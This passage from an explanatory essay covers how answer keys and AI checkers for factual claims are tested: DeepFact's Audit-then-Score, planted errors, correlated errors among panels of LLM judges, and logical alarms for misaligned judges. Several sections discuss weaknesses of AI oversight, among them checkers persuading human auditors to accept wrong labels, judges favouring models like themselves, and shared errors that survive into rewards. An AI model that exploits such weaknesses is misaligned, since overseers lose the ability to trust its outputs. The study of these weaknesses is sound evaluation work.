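Models had even more influence in a later study. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the labels in two sets of news summaries. Where both models disagreed with the label, two human reviewers, who saw the models' reasons, sided with the models 71% of the time in one set and 87% in the other. If the reviewers couldn't agree after discussion, the researchers took a majority vote of the original label, the two reviewers and the two models. In those votes, the models decided the outcome whenever they agreed with each other. Gemini's accuracy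 on one set rose from 87.7% to 96.2% against the revised key. Many of the original labels were probably wrong, but a model's score is too high when it is measured against a key the model helped to write.

The two projects' corrections also shifted the labels in opposite directions. In ClearFacts, the share of statements labeled unsupported fell from half to 44%. Atasoy and colleagues' revisions raised the share of summaries labeled hallucinated from 51.9% to 56.2% in one set and from 18.4% to 20.5% in the other. The original labels may have had different faults, but the projects also applied different standards. Seo and colleagues' screening models accepted whatever a document strongly implied, whereas Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers used their own definitions of hallucination and labeled most disputed cases as hallucinated.

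Researchers still use ClearFacts. In *TriQua* (2026), two Qwen3.5 models scored 86.2 and 87.6 with worked examples in the prompt, close to the 88.7 that o1 achieved in 2025. These models may be no better than o1 at this task, or some of the remaining answers marked wrong may be correct because the key still contains errors.

### Planting the errors instead

Testers who put the errors into a text themselves don't need annotators to find them. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this at the French research centre EURECOM. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers mostly from Wikipedia, and had a program write five versions of each answer.

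Version A0 is a paraphrase of the correct answer. The program finds factual details in it, such as dates and quantities, but skips the subject of each sentence and any detail that shares a word with the question. A language model ranks the details by importance. The program divides the top 80% into four groups, and a language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong alternatives, so the errors accumulate from A1 to A4.

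One question is who the United States won its independence from. The correct answer, A0, is that the colonies declared independence from British rule on July 4, 1776. A1 changes the date to August 5, A2 also changes the year to 1781, A3 changes Independence Day from a federal holiday to "an unofficial event", and A4 replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

The researchers had an expert write versions for 20 of the questions to test whether the program plants errors as well as a person does. Two evaluators compared the two versions at each level without knowing which was which. They could choose the one that better fitted the intended level, accept both or reject both. Of the 80 pairs, which exclude level A0, both evaluators accepted both versions in 32 and preferred opposite versions in only two. The program's errors were statistically no worse than the expert's, within a margin the researchers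 had set in advance.

The evaluators agreed on 41 of the 80 pairs (51%), when chance alone would produce about 45% agreement. Their kappa was only 0.113, so their judgement is weak evidence that the levels are right. The comparison also tests only how well the program imitates an expert who plants errors, not whether either one's errors resemble those that language models make.

### RAGAS and language-model judges

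Gharsallah and colleagues then tested several checkers on the 500 answers. One was the factual correctness measure from RAGAS, a software toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims, compares them, and calculates an F1 score. The researchers also built a cheaper variant, in which an open model splits the text and a small classifier compares the claims. The language-model judges instead compared the whole answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5.

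| | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Cheaper variant | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Cheaper variant | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

Scores should fall as errors increase, so the ideal value is −1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line from A0 to A4. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores. If there are no ties, a tau of −0.86 means the checker put 93% of the pairs of versions in the right order.

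The claim-based methods did better even with the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. But the test's design favours them, because the levels reflect how many details the program changed and these methods count details. The judges also had instructions to consider how much the errors affected the answer. In the independence example, A1, A2 and A3 all still answer the question correctly, so a judge could reasonably give them similar marks. The results are good evidence that RAGAS tracks the number of errors, but much weaker evidence that judges fail to notice errors.

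All the methods also had access to the correct answer, which a checker doesn't usually have. The experiments date from 2025 and used models that are now old, so newer judges may do better.

### Planted and natural errors

A planted error counts against a checker that misses it, even if every person and every model would have overlooked it. The tester also knows exactly what changed, so they can easily measure which types of error a checker misses.

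The key can still be wrong if the original answer was false or the changed answer is still true. In an answer about tie-breaking votes in the US Senate, the program replaced "264 times" with "approximately 264 times", which is still true. In another, it changed the composer of a song from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop but left the next sentence saying that Foster composed it. A checker could detect that contradiction without any information about who wrote the song. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of problem but didn't measure how common they are.

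The bigger concern is still that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that an artificial test set reflects the procedure that created its errors. For example, the EURECOM program does not change the subjects of sentences, so it is unlikely to produce an error like the one in the biography of Dick Hanley, which confuses two people with the same name. Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong dates and 30% of confused identities. Its sensitivity would be 95% on a test with only wrong dates, but 62.5% on text where the two kinds of error are equally common.

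Planted errors can be harder or easier to catch than those that models make. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) had people create 889 altered news summaries, each with one small added error. The checkers of the time could tell these from the originals only slightly better than chance, and did clearly better on summaries written by models. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests reference checkers, the planted errors were easier for GPT-5.1, which caught 85% of the fake references made by altering real ones but 66% of those generated by a language model.

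The most encouraging result comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), whose detector was trained on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. On 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 genuine errors that people had identified. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, about 250, so only about one flag in fourteen was right. If people missed some errors, the detector's sensitivity may be below 100% and some of its apparent false alarms may be correct.

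Testing on natural errors therefore still requires people to label them, which cost Niwa and colleagues about $7.50 per claim. Planted errors can also show how many mistakes the annotators miss. *DeepFact* (2026) tests its experts with claims whose answers are already known.

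## DeepFact: revising the answer key and the checker together

"Deep research" tools search the web to answer a question and write a long report with citations, which can contain hundreds of claims. In a pilot study for *DeepFact*, one difficult claim could take hours to check because the evidence was scattered across technical papers. People's attention also faded after the first few claims. Comparing each claim only with its cited source would be quicker, but many claims have no citation, and a cited paper may be out of date or contradicted by better ones.

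Adding more annotators had limited benefit. In the pilot, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes on reports about a neighbouring branch. Second annotators often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Hidden test items for specialists

To measure how reliable such labels are, researchers at Duke University, Boston University and Amazon recruited doctoral students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in their field as first author. The students wrote research questions, three AI systems wrote reports answering them, and each student chose three reports to check. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part. They labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, contradictory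 or inconclusive, and the researchers later counted both contradictory and inconclusive sentences as "unsupported".

About a quarter of the sentences were hidden test items with known answers. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. To make an unsupported item, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report, following a list of errors they had seen models make:

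- They swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each got the credit for the other's finding.
- They changed a rate of about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300.
- A report had called persistence one of several factors in language learners' listening scores. They changed it to the primary factor.

For supported items, the researchers chose sentences that made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic, and cited a source for it. A language model and then a person confirmed that the source supported the claim. The researchers planned to have one supported item for every four unsupported ones, but the final test set has 23 supported and 120 unsupported, or about one for every five.

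The specialists got 87 of these 143 items right (60.8%). Labelling every item "unsupported" would have scored 84%. If the specialists recognised all 23 supported items, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors.

This is a poor result, but it doesn't mean that 39% of their other labels were wrong. Suppose a specialist catches 55% of unsupported claims and accepts 90% of supported ones. That specialist would score about 61% on the hidden items. Of the test claims that weren't planted errors, only 27% were unsupported, so the same specialist would label about 81% of that whole group correctly.

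### Audit-then-Score

The researchers concluded that an answer key for such reports should be open to revision. In their method, Audit-then-Score, every claim in the key has a label and a written rationale with evidence. Testing a checker then takes four steps:

1. The checker judges every claim.
2. Wherever its verdict differs from the key's label, it submits its own rationale and evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be a person or another program, compares the two rationales and accepts the change only if the checker's is stronger.
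4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the key, and only then does the checker get a score, which is the share of its verdicts that match the new version.

Suppose a report states, "The 1988 lorry ban cut traffic on the Tarnwick Bridge by a third." The answer key labels this claim "supported" because a newspaper reported that traffic fell from 6,000 vehicles a day to 4,000 that year. A checker returns "unsupported" and submits two county documents. One shows that only 300 lorries a day used the bridge before the ban, and the other shows that a bypass opened in the same month. After reading both, the auditor agrees that 300 lorries can't account for a fall of 2,000 vehicles and changes the label to "unsupported" in the new version of the key, so the checker gets the point. With a fixed key, its correct verdict would have counted as an error. If the auditor had rejected the evidence,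 the old label would have stayed and the checker would have lost the point.

In the experiment, the specialists audited their own earlier labels in three more rounds, using a stronger checker each time. SmolAgents is a general-purpose research program, and DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own checker.

| Round | Checker | Claims needing work | Share of specialists' time | Hidden items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
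| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The final score of 90.9% is higher than the 84% that labelling everything "unsupported" would earn, so the specialists hadn't simply become more suspicious. They must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors. But they could have wrongly rejected up to 13 of the 23 supported items and still reached that score, so the hidden items are a weak test of whether auditing made them reject too many true claims. No comparison group reconsidered its labels without a checker's help, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

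### DeepFact-Eval and its rivals

The resulting answer key, DeepFact-Bench, contains these 621 claims and another 323 from computer science reports. The checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then generates follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and searches again if there still isn't enough evidence.

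On the 621 test claims, DeepFact's checker was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, the Google-based checker, and 14.3 points more accurate than GPTResearcher, a report-writing program that the researchers adapted for checking. All three used GPT-4.1, now an old model. The shares of unsupported claims caught are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
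|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 80% | negligible |
| GPTResearcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 76% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | about 56% | $0.21 |

About 61% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have beaten SAFE. SAFE scored low partly because the scoring counted a whole sentence as rejected if SAFE rejected any part of it. If SAFE accepted each true part 80% of the time, independently, it would accept only 41% of true sentences with four parts. GPTResearcher instead accepted nearly everything. DeepFact-Eval did much better than either, but it cost six times as much as GPTResearcher. At a similar cost, it led by about seven points.

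### Can a checker talk an auditor into a mistake?

Language models can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer, so auditors might accept changes that make the key worse. *DeepFact* reports how the specialists' answers to the hidden items changed after they saw a checker's verdict. The percentages match the first audited round and convert to these counts:

| Before the audit | Items | Specialist right afterwards | Specialist wrong afterwards |
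|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Only the checker right | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The specialists accepted 80% of the checker's correct challenges and 17% of its incorrect ones, so they were weighing the evidence and not just deferring to the checker. However, SmolAgents was the weakest of the three checkers, and a stronger one may be more persuasive when it is wrong. The specialists also spent less than a third as much time per claim in the last round as in the first. The researchers attributed this to growing familiarity with the reports, but the specialists may also have begun to trust the checker.

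One of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes shows how this could happen. A report stated that some researchers propose training special models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because the cited paper describes another team's work in those terms. A person checked the other team's paper and found that the team had used existing models as judges. An auditor would probably have accepted DeepFact-Eval's rationale, even after checking it against the cited paper.

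The researchers also tried a stricter rule that required both a human auditor and a program to approve each change. The final accuracy was 90.2% instead of 90.9%, a difference of one item. Either the specialists were approving few bad changes, or the program tended to approve the same ones.

The hidden items protect fairly well against persuasion, because a specialist who gives in to a bad argument about one of them lowers the score. But each planted error has a definite answer, and an auditor may be easier to mislead about a real claim on which published studies conflict.

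### A key that its top scorer helped to write

DeepFact-Eval proposed changes to the answer key in two of the three audited rounds, and the researchers then used that key to rank it against rival tools. They did not use the rival tools to dispute the labels, because none had done better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items.

GPTResearcher's verdicts differed from the final key on about 190 claims. To match DeepFact-Eval's score, it would have needed an auditor to overturn about 45 labels in its favour on claims where DeepFact-Eval had matched the key. That seems unlikely for a program that accepted nearly four-fifths of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably real, but an audit of these differences might have made it smaller. Helping to write the key also doesn't guarantee a high score, since SmolAgents did so in the first audited round and scored only 68.8%.

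The hidden items are the best evidence against favouritism, because the researchers fixed the answers before any checker saw them. But the same team designed both the planted errors and DeepFact-Eval, whose follow-up questions cover the kind of detail the team altered. Errors planted by outsiders would make a fairer test.

The team also ran DeepFact-Eval on older test sets and investigated its disagreements with their labels. In ExpertQA, a collection of experts' questions answered by language models, specialists rejudged 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. In 12 of 29 disputes over SciFact's scientific claims, the researchers found that SciFact's own evidence didn't support its label. For the other 17, specialists compared SciFact's rationale with DeepFact-Eval's without knowing which was which. They could decide on ten, and preferred SciFact's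 in six of those. A strong checker's disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not to assume the label is wrong.

### Errors that nobody disputes

In the first audited round, the specialist and the checker were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden items, and none of those labels improved. Because auditors chose between the specialist's verdict and the checker's, the score in that round could not exceed 127 of 143, or 89%. Later checkers could raise this limit by finding evidence that everyone had missed. After using programs as auditors, the researchers similarly concluded that the quality of the key depends more on finding new evidence than on who judges the disputes.

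Thirteen hidden items were still wrong at the end. ClearFacts has no count of the errors left in its uninspected labels. But the hidden items, like any planted errors, cover only the kinds of mistake the researchers thought to plant.

About a month later, the specialists judged the ordinary claims again, when they could see all the checkers' verdicts. They gave the same answer 92.7% of the time. This is a weaker test because it measures consistency, and someone who misunderstood a paper the first time may well misunderstand it again.

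### Replacing the human auditor

Specialists are expensive, and DeepFact-Bench took them and the researchers over 400 hours, so the researchers plan to have programs do most of the auditing in future. They tested this by having SmolAgents and the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audit one another. In every pairing, the result was more accurate on the hidden items than the audited program alone.

All three programs ran on OpenAI's models, and two had the same design, so they probably share some mistakes. If models write the reports, check them and settle the disputes, an error those models share could enter the answer key and stay there. Later checkers would then be marked correct for repeating it. The retrieved papers only partly protect against this, as with other checkers that look things up.

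The researchers propose two safeguards. People would audit the key again once programs had changed more than 5% of its labels, or about 47 of the 944. The hidden items would also show whether the key was getting worse. Neither would reliably catch a mistake that was in the key from the start and that the programs shared, because no program would propose changing it.

The hidden items also depend on people's judgement, because the researchers themselves verified that each alteration had made the sentence false. Many of the reports' original sentences were already wrong, so an alteration could accidentally correct one. For example, if a report had confused two papers, swapping them would correct the sentence. The specialists later confirmed 142 of the 143 answers, but this wasn't an independent check, since the researchers had first explained how they made the items. Still, verifying one altered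 detail is much easier than judging an unfamiliar claim from scratch, and outsiders could repeat the work.

The items will become less useful with reuse. The researchers plan to continue until the key is correct on all 143, but a perfect score on familiar items would be little evidence that the other labels are correct. Using new items in each round would avoid this problem.

### How thermometers improved without a perfect thermometer

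Early users of thermometers faced a similar difficulty, because testing a thermometer seems to require a better one. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists used imperfect standards to build better instruments, then used those instruments to correct the standards. He calls this "epistemic iteration". In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he says that people instinctively expect science to start from a firm foundation, but in practice it repeatedly doesn't.

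For example, people first judged heat by touch. Simple instruments that showed only whether something was hotter or colder mostly agreed with touch, so people had reason to trust them. They could then use the instruments to correct their sense of touch. If someone warms one hand, chills the other and puts both in the same bowl of water, the water will feel warmer to the chilled hand, but the instrument will give one reading.

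NYU lecture slides on the book *Inventing Temperature* give an example in which the correction is easy to calculate. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, the vessel would have to start at the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, then setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment.

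Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 44°C, and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50°C, the readings are

first: 0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 50 = 44.6

second: 0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 44.6 = 44.06

third: 0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 44.06 = 44.006

Each repetition removes 90% of the error remaining from the initial guess, because the liquids affect the result nine times as much as the guess does. But if the thermometer always reads two degrees too high, repetition won't correct that error, and the readings will settle just as closely on 46.

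Audit-then-Score also reduced errors round by round, from 56 wrong hidden items to 28, then about 20, then 13. However, each round used a stronger checker. Repeating a round with the same checker would correct few of the mistakes it shared with the specialists.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury thermometers made of two different kinds of glass read 354°C and 360.5°C, according to NYU. Changing the density of the air inside an air thermometer, by contrast, altered its reading by only about 0.3°C at most. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) stresses that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but didn't prove it correct.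 Scientists still had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

Thermometry could correct itself partly because faults showed up as disagreements, and Audit-then-Score shares this feature. Both processes also keep the existing standard until there is a good reason to change it. But correction in thermometry also depended on comparing instruments that worked in different ways. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical one and several filled with alcohol, and the results converged on about −40°C. Such different instruments were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount. The checkers in DeepFact were much more alike, and the same specialists did the auditing throughout.

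Regnault also assumed that an object has only one temperature at a given moment. Many claims in research reports have a similarly definite answer, such as the number of people in a study. Others don't, such as one report's claim that a method of scheduling construction work is the "most promising". *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that people can't standardise the meaning of quality of life as they can that of temperature. The evidence can also change. SciFact marked as true a claim that certain ADHD drugs don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Dated versions of an answer key can handle such changes if someone keeps looking for them.

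Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of improvement brings people closer to the truth. Chang thinks truth can't serve as a usable measure of progress, and instead judges progress by qualities such as accuracy and consistency. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2022) argues that successful measurement provides limited but real knowledge of stable features of the world.

Researchers could apply Regnault's test to answer keys without settling that dispute. Two groups of specialists could start from the same reports and revise their keys separately, using checkers built on different companies' models. If each claim was either supported or not, and the final keys disagreed on 10% of claims, the two keys' error rates would average at least 5%. Close agreement would be more encouraging than a high score from one team, although both keys could still contain the same mistakes.

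## Panels of checkers with no answer key

People without an answer key can run several checkers and take the majority verdict, much as Regnault compared thermometers with one another because he had no better standard. They hope that checkers from different companies make different mistakes, so that when the checkers agree, they are probably right.

If the checkers' mistakes are independent, a majority vote can be much more accurate than a single checker. Suppose three checkers are each right on 80% of claims. All three are right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right on 89.6% of claims. With nine such checkers, the majority is right on 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each does better than chance, a majority vote gets closer to certainty as the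 number of voters grows. But if three checkers always make the same mistakes, their majority is right on only 80% of claims, the same as one checker.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent language-model judges are of one another. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. For MNLI and SNLI, each judge decided whether a short text supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, each judge chose the more likely of two explanations for a sequence of events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the answer key. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

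| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error. The number of effective votes comes from a formula that survey statisticians use when people in the same group tend to give similar answers:

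effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If r is 0, nine judges count as nine votes. If r is 1, they always err on the same items and count as one. On MNLI, r was about 0.39, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation would barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6 votes. (The formula describes how much an average of the votes would vary. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority.)

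Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on 91% of the unanimous items and only 63% of the others.

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates a panel's value, because finding the best judge requires an answer key. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so picking one at random would on average have been 4.5 points less accurate than using the panel. A panel is therefore reasonable protection against choosing a poor judge.

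### Could ambiguous questions explain it?

The items came from a collection by Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They deliberately chose MNLI and SNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. One text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the statement says that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people thought the text supported the statement, and fifty thought it neither supported nor contradicted it. Whichever label the answer key uses, the judges who chose the other will be marked wrong together. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) generalize this to judges that give scores, proving that random noise in the standard used to assess the judges looks exactly like an error they all share.

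The judges may also have learned the original labels, which were public. In one SNLI item, a woman wearing headphones is sitting on a bench, and the statement to be checked is that she is listening to music. The original label was "supported", but 93 of the hundred people chose "neither". The new majority overturned 32% of the original labels in the MNLI collection, so judges that had memorised those labels would make many of the same "errors".

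The people and the judges also had different instructions. People chose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither", whereas the judges had to choose between the technical terms "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and about half of these mistakes were answers of "contradiction". If the judges understood "contradiction" differently from how people understood "definitely incorrect", the difference would affect the whole panel.

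These explanations probably account for some of the correlation. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to an r of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 for the whole set. The correlation was highest on RewardBench, whose answer key doesn't depend on a vote among a hundred people.

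Kohli also simulated panels of people by randomly drawing ten of the hundred human labels for each item. The draws have only the item in common, so they show how much correlation human disagreement alone produces. On MNLI, ten labels were equivalent to 5.8 effective votes, which implies an r of only 0.08. Most of the judges' shared error therefore seems to have another cause.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

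Choosing judges from different companies did little to make them more independent. Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair on MNLI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the panel's average correlation to 0.46 and lowered its accuracy to 69.2%. These models are now old, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

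*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for which company made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend in 130 models. It compared only models from different developers and used a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy.

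Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this trend. When a key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike* also found that judges favour models similar to themselves, which mistakes in the keys can't explain. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

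In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a majority vote among more recent models. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions. Four models did better, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As with Kohli's judges, though, the majority did much better than the average model, which scored 74.6%.

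On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answer. This is weak evidence, because fifteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a document the models hadn't been given, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

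Even a real reduction in correlation may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts alone. If each accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Replacing one with a more independent checker, so that r drops to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but replacing one with a checker that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. Accuracy can therefore matter more than difference.

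Their measurements fit this. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

In all of these experiments, every model judged the same material or answered from memory. None of the experiments tested checkers that used different evidence, for example one that consulted the county's records about the Tarnwick Bridge and another that read old newspapers. Using different evidence seems more promising than buying a third checker that searches the same web pages.

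### What averaging leaves behind

A judge's score for a text can be divided into three parts: the text's real quality, an error that all the judges share, and an error specific to that judge. Averaging the judges' scores shrinks only the last part. Suppose nine judges score articles out of ten, and all of them give two extra points to any article with a long list of references. Suppose also that their individual errors are independent and typically about 1.5 points. Averaging the nine scores shrinks the individual errors to about half a point (1.5 ÷ √9 = 0.5), but the two extra points remain, and would remain even with ninety judges.

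A shared error moves all the judges' scores together, so it doesn't show up as disagreement. If the average score is eight, the article may deserve an eight, or it may deserve a six and have a long list of references that raised its scores. The nine scores are the same in both cases, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that testers need either an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the judges.

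A panel protects against errors made by only one judge, but not against errors that all the judges share. Shared errors do more harm when someone uses the average score to choose among many texts. If a developer generates 100 articles and keeps the one with the highest average, articles with long reference lists are more likely to be chosen. Training a model on a checker's scores can have the same effect, as with the training methods that rewarded irrelevant claims.

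### An alarm that needs no answer key

Physicists test a suspect instrument by feeding it a known signal. Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, a researcher at Data Engines, has worked on what testers can prove without one. He starts with the problem that each checker needs another checker, which he calls "infinite monitoring chains". To address it, he looks for combinations of verdicts that can't all be right.

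The simplest case has two checkers and two possible verdicts. Suppose the checkers review the same 100 claims and disagree on 30. If each claim has one correct verdict, exactly one checker is wrong on each of those 30, so at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes. A company that requires both to be at least 90% accurate on these claims can be certain that at least one has failed, without knowing the correct verdict on any claim. This works even if the checkers' errors are correlated.

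It also applies to checkers already in use. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts in the study of fact-checking on X, with one rating the post true and the other rating it false. At least one of the two checkers must therefore have been wrong on 6.8% or more of all the posts in the study.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) built a more demanding version in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. It requires each checker to be right on more than half of the true claims and more than half of the false ones, and uses only the number of times each checker gave each verdict. The alarm tries every possible number of false claims and sounds only if none would allow both checkers to meet the requirement.

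Suppose one checker flags 60 of 100 claims as false and another flags 20. If 60 claims are false, the second checker fails because it caught at most 20 of them, or 33%. But if 30 are false, both could pass. The first could have caught all 30 and accepted 40 of the 70 true claims, while the second could have caught 20 and accepted all 70. The alarm stays silent because both checkers pass under at least one possible answer key. If they had flagged 90 and five claims, the alarm would have sounded because both could not pass under any key.

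### The 25 comparisons

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates the method with 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a public test. Grader 1 was GPT-4, and grader 2 was the majority view of the test's authors. For each pair, each grader could prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call a tie.

| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
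| Verdicts by grader 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Verdicts by grader 2 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Grader 2's verdicts that grader 1 matched | 3 of 4 | 10 of 18 | 3 of 3 |

He mistakenly reports that no answer key would make both graders right more than half the time on every verdict, and concludes that the alarm should sound. The last row of the table shows a key that would. If grader 2's verdicts were the key, both graders would pass, because grader 2 would be right every time and grader 1 would be right 75%, 56% and 100% of the time on the three verdicts.

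Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses the same totals and says the alarm would go off for any requirement above 46%. The correct limit is two-thirds, because with a key of six As, 15 Bs and four ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each of the three, and no key allows more. The method is valid, but the alarm is less sensitive than he reports.

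Both graders did badly when measured against the majority vote of human experts on the same 25 pairs. Grader 1 was right on only one of the four pairs where A was better, and grader 2 on only one of the seven ties. In total, grader 1 made 11 mistakes and grader 2 made ten. They disagreed on nine pairs, which proves only that they made at least nine mistakes between them, fewer than half of the 21.

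The alarm can't identify which checker is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what is burning or how to put it out. When two checkers disagree on 30 claims, one might be wrong on all 30 and the other on none, or each might be wrong on 15. The claims may also be too vague to have one correct verdict.

The lack of an alarm is even weaker evidence about the checkers' accuracy. If two checkers agree on all 100 claims, both could be right every time or wrong every time. A company could also prevent alarms by replacing one checker with a copy of the other. A lack of warnings should therefore not count as a pass, but the alarm is still worth running because it takes few resources and its warnings need no confirmation from another checker.

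### Estimating accuracy from agreement

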